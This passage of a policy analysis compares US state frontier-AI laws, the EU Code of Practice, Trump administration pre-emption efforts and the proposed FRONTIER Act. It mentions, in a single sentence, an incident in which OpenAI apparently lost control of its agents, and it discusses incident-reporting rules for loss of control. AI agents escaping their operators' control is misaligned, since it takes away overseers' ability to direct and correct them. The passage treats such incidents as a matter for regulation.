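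Companies' conduct supports a narrower version of the Brussels effect. They usually sell the same model everywhere, so a safeguard they build into it for Europe normally protects Americans too. They can easily vary almost everything else by region, as OpenAI did with its training summaries and Meta with its Llama licences. The Code may therefore influence how developers test models worldwide, but it has not given Americans a right to see the results, and the model reports stay with regulators in Brussels.

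The law's influence is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. Several of them had safety frameworks before either the Code or SB 53 existed.

### The dispute over cost

Industry's main complaint about state regulation is that companies could face fifty different sets of rules. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Representative Obernolte's office presents a uniform federal standard as the way to prevent such a patchwork.

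That is a serious problem for a company that sells AI for hiring, insurance and medicine, where state rules differ widely. It is a weaker objection to the frontier laws, which share their thresholds and most of their definitions. A developer has to deal with three sets of officials, two general reporting deadlines and one audit. This is inconvenient for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but it gives the company little reason to stop selling models. The objection would become stronger if the next ten states each added their own requirements.

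Complying costs little, but the laws still change what developers have to do. ZwillGen warns that SB 53 may require developers to overhaul their existing policies, because a misleading statement in them can now lead to civil liability. A company that once described its safety practices in a blog post now needs lawyers to check that the description is accurate. The review costs money, but making companies check their claims is much of the law's benefit.

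The case against the EU's rules is stronger because the Code requires more work. According to CSIS, industry objected that the Code's requirement for outside evaluators went further than the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, made the same complaint about the Code in general when Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Industry has a point about outside evaluators, since Article 55 requires evaluations but doesn't say outsiders must carry them out. Bengio answered that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". A company can also decline to sign the Code, although the AI Office may still compare its methods with it.

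The GW centre claims that a draft federal bill from June would be more onerous than the EU's rules, because the bill requires an independent assessment while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The comparison is with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, whereas frontier model developers that have signed the Code normally need outside evaluators too.

### Whether transparency is enough

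Many people who dislike heavy regulation accept the state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's October report for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case from a libertarian position. It prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047 because SB 53 leaves room for experiments while giving the state data about new risks, though it adds that the law's value will depend on how California carries it out. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also presents SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence.

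The opposing argument is that evidence is of little use to an official who can't act on it. CSIS notes that Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos in April 2026, but a competitor with the same model could have released it to everyone. CSIS argues that only a binding law can guarantee restraint. It also cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

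The index supports SB 53 more than it undermines it, because it describes companies before the law made them publish anything. The Mythos example is harder for supporters of transparency to answer. Their best reply is that officials also need good evidence before they use a strong power. In June the federal government stopped two Anthropic models, and the public evidence suggests it did so over a problem that cheaper models shared.

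That reply works only if disclosure laws produce the evidence, and SB 53's reporting rules didn't when OpenAI lost control of its agents. Bailey's approach can work as a starting point only if California widens its definition of an incident, because officials can't judge what further powers they need without hearing about the failures.

### Trying to override the states without a statute

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws through a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause that July.

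President Trump then tried to do it without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps that followed:

- On 11 December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.
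- On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act.

None of these overrides a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has that power. He is right about the president, because an executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state statute. An agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation if Congress has authorized it to, but the FTC proposed only a policy statement.

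The pressure may still have worked on some legislatures. The GW centre says the executive order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow their laws. This is only partly convincing for Colorado, which had postponed its law before the order. The three states with frontier laws went ahead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

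### Court challenges so far

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which regulated the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, so the cases set no precedent. Broadband Breakfast's account of the campaign, published on 29 November, mentions no lawsuit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. The closest case is xAI's challenge to California's separate law on training data.

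If the task force sues over SB 53, it could argue that California is regulating business in other states. The law's definitions contain no geographical limit, which makes it slightly more vulnerable to that argument than New York's law. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The free-speech argument that xAI is making in its own case may be a greater threat to SB 53.

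### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft's rules for frontier models as remarkably similar in scope to the three state laws, plus audits twice a year.

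They then turned the frontier section into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. The table compares the bill with the state laws, using the bill text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

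| | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, also a continuing assessment of their safeguards |
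| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if it causes no harm |
| Stopping a model | No power | Emergency orders by the Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

The federal bill's spending test would reach companies that have only basic duties under the state laws. For example, a start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years that spent $2 billion on developing AI would need a published framework and a yearly audit under the bill. The bill's wider definition of an incident would also have covered the Hugging Face attack, provided at least one of OpenAI's models exceeded the computation threshold, which is the same in the bill as in the state laws.

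Besides reviewing a company's paperwork, the outside assessors would judge whether its safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then go to court. The power to suspend a model is much clearer than the Commission's right to "request" a withdrawal. It would also matter to Europeans, because the bill defines deployment to include supplying a model in foreign commerce.

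The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another private letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but the government could try to avoid the limit by citing a different national security reason.

### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the clause covers laws already in force. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which strongly suggests that it does, but a court would give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.

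The states would keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, their protections for children and their purchasing rules. California could therefore continue its unfair competition and nuisance case against OpenAI. California's training-data law would probably survive too, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, because they fall outside the three areas the clause names. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal law.

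For a developer, this would replace three similar programmes with one stricter one. It wouldn't reduce the work of complying with EU law, which Congress can't override, but the federal audits and assessments would produce more evidence that the developer could reuse in its reports to the AI Office.

### After the November elections

The House didn't vote on the bill before the elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills had reached the House floor. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new members take over on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

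In a document of 19 November, reported by Broadband Breakfast, Trahan now calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would meet the main objection to the earlier version of pre-emption, which would have stopped states from going further even if Congress never updated its own rules.

It would also bring back part of the patchwork, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose Congress gave developers a week to report any loss of control. New York's law would be stricter because it allows only 72 hours, but weaker because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A court could keep New York's deadline for the incidents that both laws cover, but companies couldn't be sure until it ruled.

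Senate Democrats seem more interested in new duties than in overriding the states. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, proposes mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men on 19 November asking for a plan to regulate AI from their first day. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he also suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, but he doesn't mention pre-emption.

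Democrats could have as many as 56 Senate seats, by Hickenlooper's count. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats therefore need some Republican support for stricter rules, and Republicans need Democratic votes to override the states. That makes a bargain like the FRONTIER Act plausible, but it won't come quickly. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects the patchwork to survive the elections, but sees a chance of a federal standard and closer ties with Europe. The New York law and the first Illinois duties take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.
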